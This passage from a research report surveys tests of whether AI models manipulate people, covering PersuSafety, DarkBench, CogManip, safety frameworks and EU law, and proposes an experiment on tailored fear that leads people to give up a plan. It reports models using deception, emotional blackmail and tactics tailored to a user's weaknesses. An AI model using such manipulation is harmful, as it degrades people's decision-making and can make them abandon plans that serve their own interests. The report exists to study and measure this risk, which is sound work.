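Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested whether models agree to persuade people and which tactics they use. They used their framework, PersuSafety, to give eight models 472 unethical tasks, such as financial scams, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Human annotators checked for refusals, and a judge model scored the remaining conversations for 15 tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). One tactic is "fear-mongering", or exaggerating threats to scare people into complying. Another, "manipulative emotional appeals", also includes exploiting people's fears, so the fear-mongering score alone could understate how often a model uses fear.

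Deception and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common tactics for most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used the tactics heavily in those it accepted. However, the persuader's instructions listed and defined all 15 tactics, so the scores show how models behave when given a list of manipulative tactics. They may behave quite differently without one.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 single prompts instead of conversations. The prompts, written with a model's help, were meant to provoke six "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Three judge models found such a pattern in 48 percent of the replies from 14 older models. None of the six categories is about fear or discouragement. The closest is sycophancy, which includes dishonestly reinforcing what a user already thinks. The judges found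 it in 13 percent of replies. A chatbot that told a despairing campaigner she was right to give up might be sycophantic in this sense, even without trying to persuade her of anything.

A newer test, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models a hidden goal and a description of a simulated user's weaknesses in each of 1,000 scenarios. A judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10. The test divides fear between two of them, which both averaged below 1. "False urgency" includes creating groundless panic about time or missed opportunities, and "emotional blackmail" includes hinting at catastrophe to make someone give in.

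"Perspectival subversion" means blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity or lack of professionalism, and it averaged between 2 and 3. It resembles the remark Marta's chatbot made about nervous speakers, but blaming someone for a problem is different from telling them they can't solve it.

| Test | What the model does | What the judges record | Where fear fits | Where discouragement fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
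| APE | Argues for a given statement over three rounds | An attempt, a refusal or neither | No separate category | Only if researchers add fatalistic statements |
| PersuSafety | Pursues a goal over as many as 15 turns | Refusals and 15 tactics | "Fear-mongering" and part of "manipulative emotional appeals" | No separate category |
| DarkBench | Answers one prompt | Six dark patterns | No separate category | Possibly sycophancy, if the user already despairs |
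| CogManip | Pursues a hidden goal over four turns | 15 tactics | Parts of "false urgency" and "emotional blackmail" | "Perspectival subversion" comes closest |

A model that calmly told people their efforts were pointless could score well on any of these tests, as it could on the eight cues in the Google DeepMind study.

### Refusal and ability in 2026 models

In CogManip, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total manipulation scores, each averaging above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked close to them in general ability. Yue and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.2's emotional blackmail score fell by 1.03 points when they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.36 when they told it to push for particular outcomes.

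The differences between models are more informative than the scores. The judge was told not to give zeros lightly and that even one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation. It also read the reasoning that models wrote before each reply, which the user would never see. Its scores correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.46, after an adjustment for how harshly each annotator scored.

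A low manipulation score can mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it declined to try. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but it was in the bottom two in all three reliable tests of manipulation, largely because it declined to do them. It refused every round of one manipulation test, a game in which the model has to trick someone into saying a secret word.

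Models can also decline without saying so. In another of the tests, the model has to write paragraphs that support a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64 percent of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When it did support the claim, the simulated reader gave the false answer 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across the models. If its corrections misled nobody, its overall success rate would be about 33 percent (0.36 × 0.91). A model that always complied and succeeded 63 percent of the time would look almost twice as persuasive, even though its supporting paragraphs misled the reader less often.

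Developers could easily make the same mistake when evaluating frightening messages. A developer might conclude that its model can't discourage people when the model had only refused to, and someone could then retrain it to stop refusing. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, and note that developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training.

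A model's result on one manipulation test also does little to predict its result on another. The nine tests ranked the 15 models in only loosely similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.25, and for the five most advanced models the average was zero. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.055 between model rankings in settings such as bargaining, debating and sales. It tested only six models, so each correlation is imprecise, and it studied deception rather than fear. Still, a model's honesty with customers seems a poor guide to whether it would discourage a campaigner.

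### What a simulated listener can stand in for

A simulated listener can keep a conversation going, raise objections and present every model with the same kind of person. It also lets researchers test messages too harmful to show real people. A simulated listener is enough for a test like APE, which scores only what the persuader writes. Kowal and colleagues chose to measure attempts partly because they think simulations are an unreliable guide to people's beliefs. They also argue that an attempt that fails in a test might still work on a more vulnerable person.

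Simulated listeners are a problem when a study measures how the listener reacts. In CogManip, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly linked to low resistance in the simulated user (r = −0.81). But the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses, so a tactic that did this would look effective whether or not it works on people. The same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance, so if it judged a conversation manipulative overall, that could have affected both scores. PersuSafety has a similar problem because the instructions for its "emotionally sensitive" listener describe fear-mongering as especially persuasive to that listener.

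*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judgements with the reactions of 1,035 people in the US and the UK. The participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conditions it had a hidden goal, such as making them more dependent on it. Whether a conversation contained any of PersuSafety's tactics was almost uncorrelated with how much the person's belief changed (r = −0.02). PersuSafety's rating of overall persuasiveness had a slightly stronger correlation (r = 0.14).

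The researchers then gave four models the transcripts and each person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, was typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, while predicting the average change for everyone would have been off by about 22. Models can therefore use a transcript to predict people's reactions to some extent, but far too inaccurately to tell whether a particular person would be discouraged.

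These predictions were about beliefs, and giving up a plan is probably harder to simulate. A simulated Marta could say she was staying home on Thursday, but she would never have had to face the council.

The choice of listener may also affect which model looks best. In one test by Dementaviciute's team, models tried to persuade two simulated people, one stubborn and one easily led, to eat less meat. The 15 models ranked in somewhat opposite orders for the two listeners (a correlation of −0.30), although with so few models this could be chance.

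Simulated listeners are more useful for checking whether a model changes its messages when it learns about someone. In PersuSafety's neutral tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping when it knew the listener's weaknesses. On the unethical tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for emotional appeals with emotionally sensitive listeners and 1.12 with resilient ones. But Liu and colleagues had told the models to use these weaknesses when choosing tactics. The results show that models could adapt their tactics when told to, but not whether the adapted messages would have worked better on real people.

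### Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

Researchers mean different things by tailoring, which they often call personalisation. Some match a message to someone's personality. Others give the model the person's age, sex and politics, or the person's own explanation of their views. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) is about hidden adaptation to people's physical responses. An ordinary conversation also involves some tailoring, because a model can respond to what the person has just said.

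Most of the evidence for an effect comes from studies that matched messages to personal characteristics. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charity. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), ChatGPT's personalised messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds that this was especially true of traits such as openness and extroversion. It also reports that Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found AI-written political adverts slightly more persuasive when they matched people's personalities.

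Much larger experiments suggest that tailoring adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried three methods as part of their study of 707 political issues:

- They put the person's initial rating of the issue, and their written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations along with those details and nine facts about each person, such as age and political party.
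- They trained a second model on the same information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Across all three, personalisation increased opinion change by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence changed opinions by 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be persuasive did.

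These findings are compatible, because an effect can be real but small. The two teams also made different comparisons. Matz's team compared personalised messages with generic ones. Hackenburg's team compared conversations in which the model had information beforehand with conversations in which it did not, and in both the model could adapt to what people told it.

That adaptation might matter more than the advance information. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections, although a conversation can also include more facts. Marta mentioned her nerves during the chat rather than beforehand, so her conversation would have counted as unpersonalised in this study.

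Newer research on donations also has mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies that compared personalised, falsely personalised and generic appeals. The falsely personalised appeals did worst in both. Accurate personalisation raised more money than a generic appeal only in the study where human writers addressed their own demographic group. A persuader who misjudges someone may therefore do worse than one who doesn't tailor at all, and an experiment comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones would exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

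A message can also affect how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which researchers varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot that asked people to give to charity. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Knowing someone's demographics or personality probably helps a persuader slightly. Pooled fear appeal studies likewise found that traits such as age and anxiety made little difference. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o people's demographic details and personality scores, it got no better at predicting how far their beliefs would move (the correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453). Such a profile would not have revealed that Marta shakes in front of a crowd.

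Hackenburg's average tailoring effect of 0.43 points doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people, such as those with a specific doubt that a model could target. The average would be the same if tailoring had no effect on 95 percent of participants and moved the other 5 percent by 8.6 points.

### Three things a model could fit to a person

A model could tailor a frightening message to a person by varying which danger it names, how close that danger seems, and which of the person's reasons for hope it attacks.

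| What the model tailors | What it could focus on with Marta | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger it names | Damage to her house, or harm to a frail neighbour | Matz's team matched messages to personal characteristics, with some success |
| How close the danger seems | The river in general, or her own street | In Vlasceanu's climate experiment, making the problem feel closer raised belief slightly, but everyone in that group got the same intervention |
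| Which reason for hope it attacks | Her trust in the council, her ability to speak, or her belief that levees work | Hackenburg's team gave models people's own explanations of their political views, which added less than 1 point |

The first two could easily work against a persuader who wants Marta to give up. If she pictures the water reaching a frail neighbour, or her own front door, she has more reason to go to the meeting. Witte's model predicts this as long as she still thinks that she can speak there and that speaking would help. Making the danger seem closer should discourage her mainly if it also makes the flood look unstoppable.

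Attacking a person's reasons for hope is a more direct way to cause resignation, and knowing the person should help most with this. A general warning that councils ignore residents would not affect Ravi's trust in flood boards, but an argument about why they worked for his cousin but would not work for him might weaken it. In a conversation, a model could ask people why they think their plan will work.

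There is some evidence that models can change beliefs that people hold for their own reasons. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues cite that work as an example of personalised persuasion, in which the participant supplies the context. But losing faith in a conspiracy theory is very different from losing faith in one's own plan, and people may more strongly defend a plan they care about.

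The low figure in the table's third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models people's reasons for holding a political opinion, not their reasons for thinking that an action would work, and let each model decide how to use them. Their average therefore can't show whether people would give up a plan if a model targeted the belief that supports it.

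## When frightening someone counts as harmful manipulation

Accurate information can frighten people and make them give up. Marta may end her campaign if she learns from a chatbot that the council has already spent the levee money elsewhere, but the chatbot should still tell her. An evaluation that counted a message as manipulation whenever it led someone to abandon a plan would favour models that give people false hope, so evaluators need a rule for deciding which discouraging messages count as manipulation.

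### Judging how the influence works

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by its process. In their account, a model's reply is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to change or strengthen what people believe, prefer or do.
- It exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
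- It is likely to "subvert or degrade" people's decision-making.

Rational persuasion also changes minds, but with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach, for instance, might give a client good evidence for exercising and also shame him about his body.

They draw on the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who separates influence that bypasses reasoning from influence that counters it. People don't notice the first kind. With the second, they are aware of an emotion or desire, but it conflicts with their considered judgement. Frightening messages often work in the second way. Marta, for example, knew she was nervous and had decided to speak anyway, until the chatbot gave her nerves more weight than she had.

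The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, describes manipulation as putting someone into a "faulty mental state". Terror of a trivial risk would be an example.

On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it treats their reasoning as an obstacle. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm. Other considerations can outweigh it, as when someone lies to get a stubborn neighbour out of a burning house. Outcome harm is the damage that results from the influence, and honest persuasion can cause it too. In their example, a person follows sensible advice about diet and develops an eating disorder.

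### Judging what happens afterwards

The alternative is to call influence harmful manipulation only if it leads to harm. This avoids treating every exaggerated sentence as a safety problem, and it fits how most laws work.

But outcomes are hard to judge before a model's release. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that encouraging people to count calories helps some and endangers others who are already underweight. Evaluators can observe what a model writes much more reliably than they can predict how it will affect everyone who reads it.

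Judging by outcome also raises the question of whose harm counts. Akbulut and colleagues say a harmful outcome depends on whether the change is bad for the person influenced. Marta might have a more pleasant Thursday at home, but losing the levee would harm her whole street. A measure based only on her interests could record no harm.

The two approaches disagree about some of these invented replies:

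- A chatbot tells Walter, accurately, that his cancer is incurable and that more chemotherapy will probably gain him little time. He is frightened and cancels his next round.
- A chatbot accurately describes what a flood would do to Joan's kitchen. It doesn't mention that the council will supply flood boards and fit them for free. She puts the subject out of her mind.
- A chatbot tells Ravi that engineers have found a crack in the dam upstream. Nobody has found one. He stops fitting his boards because they would be useless if the dam burst.

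| Reply | Judged by process | Judged by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's true prognosis | Rational persuasion | Harmful if he loses months he would have valued, helpful if he avoids pointless treatment |
| Joan's true threat without the remedy | Disputed | Harmful if the river floods her house, harmless if it stays low |
| Ravi's invented threat | Manipulation, even if he checks the story and ignores it | Harmful only if he acts on it and someone suffers |

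Judging by process works better in Walter's and Ravi's cases. A chatbot shouldn't be blamed for an honest prognosis, or excused for a lie because a dry summer made it harmless. But even an accurate prognosis might fail El-Sayed and colleagues' test if it were full of medical jargon, because they don't count arguments in language the listener can't understand as rational persuasion.

### When a true threat leaves out the remedy

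There is a reasonable defence of what Joan's chatbot said. Fear can be a fitting response to danger, and someone who feels nothing on learning that her kitchen will probably flood may not have understood. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can properly inform a decision. They reserve "fearmongering" for exaggerating or inventing dangers, which includes presenting isolated incidents as a trend. Joan's chatbot neither exaggerated nor invented a danger. It also couldn't have told her everything about the danger, because any description leaves something out.

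The reply to this defence is that Joan had to judge both the danger and what she could do about it, and the chatbot informed her only about the danger. Her fear was proportionate to the flood risk, but doing nothing made little sense given her options. She may not even have formed a false belief, since she might never have thought about flood boards.

El-Sayed and colleagues list this kind of omission as a persuasive mechanism, under "cherry-picking". They rate the group it belongs to as an intermediate risk, below deception and fearmongering, partly because anyone who gives information has to select and arrange it. So leaving something out can degrade a person's reasoning, but doesn't always.

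A workable rule would count an omission as manipulative when the missing fact bears on a decision the person has raised, a reasonable person would want to know it before deciding, and the model had it or could easily have looked it up. Joan's chatbot fails if it had access to the council's offer. Walter's passes unless it left out something like a promising drug trial. Marta's probably fails even if councils do tend to decide in advance, because it didn't tell her she could send her speech in writing or ask a friend to read it.

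This rule doesn't require evaluators to show that the model meant to discourage anyone. Google DeepMind's 2024 definition covers replies that are *likely* to degrade decision-making, while its 2026 paper describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's reasoning. The 2024 definition is easier to apply to language models, because their intentions are hard to establish.

### Google's threshold

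Google DeepMind introduced its harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version, Google calls research on the subject nascent. To reach the threshold, a model must be able to change both beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm beyond what would be expected without generative AI.

The threshold therefore combines process and outcome, since it requires a manipulative ability that could do severe damage. Google also places the threshold under misuse, which it defines as harm caused by "threat actors" who exploit a model. A chatbot that discouraged people without anyone intending it would fit that category poorly.

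The April 2026 version added lower tiers meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), but not manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post by frontierrisk, welcomes the lower tiers but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism matters here because someone has to decide how many discouraged people would amount to severe harm.

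Google published manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, in its model card and a separate safety framework report. Akbulut and colleagues used the same model in their experiments and expand on those results with figures on how often it used manipulative cues. They treat those figures as a measure of process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm, but neither measure can detect resignation.

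### European law and the code of practice

One ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

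Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. That is fair for the harm requirement, but the condition about informed decisions concerns how the person reaches a decision. An honest prognosis should therefore be safe under Article 5, however badly the patient takes it. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it probably wouldn't protect Marta from a chatbot that exploited her stage fright.

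The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus as examples from 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the code must follow a structured process to identify large-scale risks, based partly on what the model can do. They must also assess four risks named in the code, including harmful manipulation.

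The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour *or* beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the means. The "or" makes the description broader than Google's threshold, because a change in behaviour is enough. Personalised targeting is also relevant to a model that tailors frightening messages to the person it is talking to.

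### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a severe risk, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion.

OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits "measurable" and "immediate or irreversible" least well, and its novelty is debatable because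 people have always manipulated each other.

The replacement measures fit some kinds of discouragement better than others. A limit on political campaigning should apply to a party that uses ChatGPT to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting, but it has little bearing on a private conversation in which the chatbot talks someone out of a plan. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation even though its own framework leaves that out.

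Anthropic's answer also differs between documents. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is dated July and was still current in December 2026, according to Anthropic. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It says developers may need to show that their own models aren't inclined to manipulate, but it has no threshold for models that are very good at manipulation.

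However, Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. Anthropic says the framework also covers cyber offence, weapons that could cause mass casualties, and AI sabotage and loss of control. These four risks are essentially the same as those in the EU code. Anthropic now assesses persuasion, which it previously excluded, though not under the policy that sets out its own view of catastrophic risk.

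### If many people give up and nobody is deceived

Suppose 200,000 people tell a chatbot they plan to vote for new flood defences in a referendum. Normally, 80 percent of them would vote. The chatbot describes the flood danger accurately and adds, also accurately, that a single vote hardly ever decides anything. It leaves out that the last referendum of this kind failed by only 4,000 votes. This time 77 percent vote, which is 6,000 fewer people, and the proposal fails by 5,000 votes.

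Nobody in this example has come to believe anything false, and each person has lost at most one vote. The table gives one interpretation of how each text would apply.

| Text | Would this count as harm? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's threshold | Possibly | Beliefs have to change but needn't become false, and the harm must be severe |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Uncertain | No false belief is necessary, but the omission would have to count as manipulative or deceptive, and the harm as significant |
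| EU code of practice | Probably, if someone planned it | A change in a large population's behaviour is enough, and the code aims to protect democracy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | OpenAI handles persuasion elsewhere |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | It has no persuasion threshold |

None of these texts rules out the case on the grounds that people's beliefs stayed true. The bigger obstacles to calling it harmful manipulation are showing that leaving out the earlier result was manipulative and that thousands of tiny losses add up to one large one. Akbulut and colleagues recognise the second problem. One reason they give for measuring small individual harms in experiments is that these could add up to a large social harm.

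### Whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks

The case for including it rests partly on how chatbots work. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long conversation, shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. Nobody could review more than a tiny fraction of those conversations. A company can forbid manipulation in its usage rules, but it won't know how much damage a breach could do unless it has measured what the model can do.

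OpenAI's decision drew criticism for this sort of reason. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the original framework and objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category, which covers risks that don't yet qualify for full tracking. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

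One counterargument comes from Google, which argues that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other kinds of misuse and that society can defend itself. One might add that journalists can expose a campaign, for instance. Google therefore argues against very costly security for models capable of manipulation, though it still tracks the risk. Manipulation is also hard to measure, since even experts barely agreed on which replies contained manipulative cues. The effects may be small in ordinary use, as they were when a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on basic income for eight weeks.

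The argument from speed is weaker for resignation than for false beliefs. Journalists can correct a rumour about a cracked dam, but people who have quietly given up have little reason to complain, so the vote may be over before anyone notices. Poor understanding of the risk is a good reason not to attach drastic consequences to a threshold, but it doesn't justify failing to measure the risk. Google DeepMind's experiments show that testing with human participants is feasible.

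No experiment has yet shown an AI model making large numbers of people give up on something they intended to do, so an exploratory threshold like Google's seems about right. This holds only if the tests behind it can detect people giving up.

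## A design for testing tailored fear and disengagement

An experiment could directly test whether a model can tailor fear to a person so that they give up. The protocol proposed here borrows from earlier studies, but nobody has run it, and its sample sizes depend on a guess about how many people would act if nobody discouraged them.

The test concerns young street trees, which often die in dry summers if nobody waters them. Some people care about this, and a research team could make up for any harm by paying for new trees. The action is to record a one-minute statement asking the council for more watering. A partner charity would pass the statement on. Recording it takes some nerve, so people can have doubts like Marta's.

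### Who takes part and what they do

A week before the conversation, volunteers rate from 0 to 100 how serious tree loss is where they live, how likely it is to get worse and how likely they are to record a statement. Only people who score at least 70 on all three go on to the main study, so that everyone in it starts with a plan to record a statement that they could give up. Behaviour also changed most among existing supporters in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

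Volunteers also rate their efficacy beliefs and write a few sentences about why they expect a statement to help and what might put them off. These answers form their profile. Researchers should also ask how much volunteers already know about the subject, because *Sensed but Not Told* mentions a study in which the effect of deceptive AI-written arguments varied with people's knowledge and involvement.

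On a Tuesday, each participant talks with a chatbot for about ten minutes. It delivers three messages written in advance and answers each reply in a sentence or two, without adding new arguments. Participants then answer the questions on threat, efficacy, avoidance and manipulation from the minimum set of measures. They have until midnight on Thursday to record their statement, and the charity records who does.

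The researchers don't rely on ratings of how persuasive the messages were. In the second study in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, participants gave an average of 13.7 percent of their bonuses to charities with personalised appeals and 11.1 percent to those with generic appeals, but they did not rate the personalised appeals as significantly more persuasive.

### The arms and the explanations they test

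The messages present the threat in either a mild or a vivid version. In the mild version, participants read that some young trees die in dry summers. In the vivid version, they read about their street in ten years, with empty tree pits along the pavement and elderly neighbours kept indoors by the heat.

There are three efficacy conditions. Encouraging messages give examples of councils that watered more trees after residents spoke up, and add that a minute of plain talk is enough. Discouraging messages point out that councils often set budgets before they hear from residents, and that a hesitant recording can make a cause look weak. The remaining messages don't mention efficacy. Crossing these conditions with the two threat levels gives six combinations.

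A later study could try to raise one efficacy belief while lowering the other. Bigsby and Albarracín found no fear appeal experiment that had tried this.

Only the discouraging messages have tailored versions. In these, the model uses a person's profile to attack that person's reasons for hope. Suppose Ravi expects his statement to help because his cousin's street got its trees watered that way, while Joan trusts the charity but hates the sound of her own voice. The model would argue to Ravi that his cousin's street was a special case, and its messages to Joan would focus on how a nervous voice comes across.

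A computer then decides at random whether Ravi and Joan get their own messages or each other's. Across many such pairs, the truly and falsely tailored messages differ on average only in whether they fit the reader. Researchers should pair people whose reasons for hope differ, so that few get a well-fitting message by accident. They should also remove identifying details, since one person's worries will reach a stranger.

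None of the messages should claim to be personal. *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment* describes a study in which telling people whether a message was standard or tailored could itself change what they expected from it and how they behaved.

| Messages | Arms | Rival explanation that researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation of the same length, about recycling | 1 | People would have dropped the plan anyway, or any long chat tires them |
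| Generic, encouraging, mild or vivid | 2 | Dwelling on the danger stops people, whatever they read about efficacy |
| Generic, no efficacy content, mild or vivid | 2 | Leaving out the remedy does as much as attacking it |
| Generic, discouraging, mild or vivid | 2 | True tailoring looks strong only because badly fitting messages are weak |
| Falsely tailored, discouraging, mild or vivid | 2 | Detailed messages discourage people whether or not they fit |
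| Truly tailored, discouraging, mild or vivid | 2 | Comparing the two levels shows whether tailored discouragement needs fear |
| Human-written, generic, discouraging, vivid | 1 | Any competent discouraging text would work as well as the model's |

Tailoring the other generic messages too would add eight arms and almost 12,000 people, without helping to show whether a model can discourage anyone.

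Earlier results show why the design needs generic arms. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues. Messages based on the reader's real details moved opinions by 4.83 points, those based on wrong details by 3.12 points, and untargeted ones by 6.20 points. The 1.7-point gap between real and wrong details could be due to chance. Even if it was not, tailoring had no advantage, because the untargeted messages did at least as well.

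The researchers should hire experienced campaigners as the human writers and pay them by results, because weak writers would make the model look more capable than it is. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, GPT-4.5's appeals received 14.2 percent of participants' bonuses, against 12.7 percent for appeals by writers trained in behavioural science. The model's lead was larger against members of the public competing for a $10 prize, at 13.3 to 10.5 percent.

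### What to calculate

The main quantity is the fall in action under true tailoring beyond the fall under false tailoring. If each word below stands for the percentage of people in that arm who record a statement, then

**(neutral − true) − (neutral − false) = false − true**

Suppose 45 percent of participants record an action after the neutral conversation, 40 percent after falsely tailored messages and 35 percent after truly tailored ones. Compared with the neutral conversation, action falls by 5 percentage points under false tailoring and 10 under true tailoring, so true tailoring reduces action by an extra 5 points.

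The neutral rate cancels out of the formula, but the researchers still need to know it. If it were 35 percent, false tailoring would have raised action by 5 points and true tailoring would have left it unchanged. The formula would still give 5, even though the model had not lowered action below the neutral rate.

Everyone whom the computer assigned to an arm should count, including people discouraged enough to quit halfway through the conversation.

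A fall in action counts as resignation only if efficacy beliefs drop while threat beliefs stay steady. A small study could easily miss a fall in threat beliefs, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. The researchers should choose a margin beforehand, such as 3 points out of 100, and show that any fall is smaller. This is feasible with 1,470 people per arm, because with a standard deviation of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 1.4 points either side of the estimated difference.

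Group averages could still mix people who deny the danger with people who give up. The researchers should also count how many people in each arm show the whole pattern: a steady threat rating, a fall in efficacy larger than the scale's usual noise, and no recording. Some people will show this pattern by chance, but that should happen about equally often under true and false tailoring, so a difference between the arms would still be informative.

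### Why mediation analysis can't prove the route

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It might suggest, for instance, that lower efficacy beliefs explain 60 percent of the fall in recordings, but that figure alone would be weak evidence.

The computer randomly assigned messages but not efficacy beliefs, so the people whose confidence fell most may also have been the busiest or least committed, and might have skipped the recording anyway. Others may have decided to skip it and then told themselves it was pointless. Either could make the 60 percent figure too high.

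Randomly varying the efficacy content shows whether discouraging content lowers action, but that content might work partly by annoying people. A more convincing test would try to reverse the effect, using two more arms. Both groups would first have a truly tailored conversation. One would then read an accurate account of statements that had changed councils' plans, with tips for nervous speakers, while the other would read something equally long and pleasant about a different subject. If efficacy beliefs and recordings recovered only in the first group, it would be much more plausible that discouraging content lowers action by weakening efficacy beliefs.

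### How many people it takes

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives an approximate formula for comparing two percentages:

**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

n is the number of people per arm, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no effect. The 0.842 gives 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

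For a fall from 40 to 35 percent, p̄ is 0.375. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.342 and 0.576, and the square of their sum is about 3.677. Dividing by 0.0025, the square of the 5-point difference, gives about 1,470 people per arm, and detecting a smaller fall would take far more.

| Fall from 40 percent | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,470 |
| 3 points | 4,130 |
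| 1.7 points | 12,900 |

A 3-point fall was enough to decide the invented referendum on flood defences, so 5 points is a compromise between detecting effects that matter and keeping the study affordable. Even if a study with 1,470 people per arm found the same rate under true and false tailoring, the confidence interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 points, which includes a 3-point fall.

Testing whether fear makes tailoring more discouraging requires more people. The test measures an interaction, which is the gap between true and false tailoring with vivid messages minus the same gap with mild ones. Because this calculation uses four noisy rates instead of two, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many people per cell (one combination of tailoring and threat level), or roughly 2,950. A post on the research blog Data Colada gives the same rule and calculates that keeping the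 original number per cell would cut the power from 80 to 51 percent.

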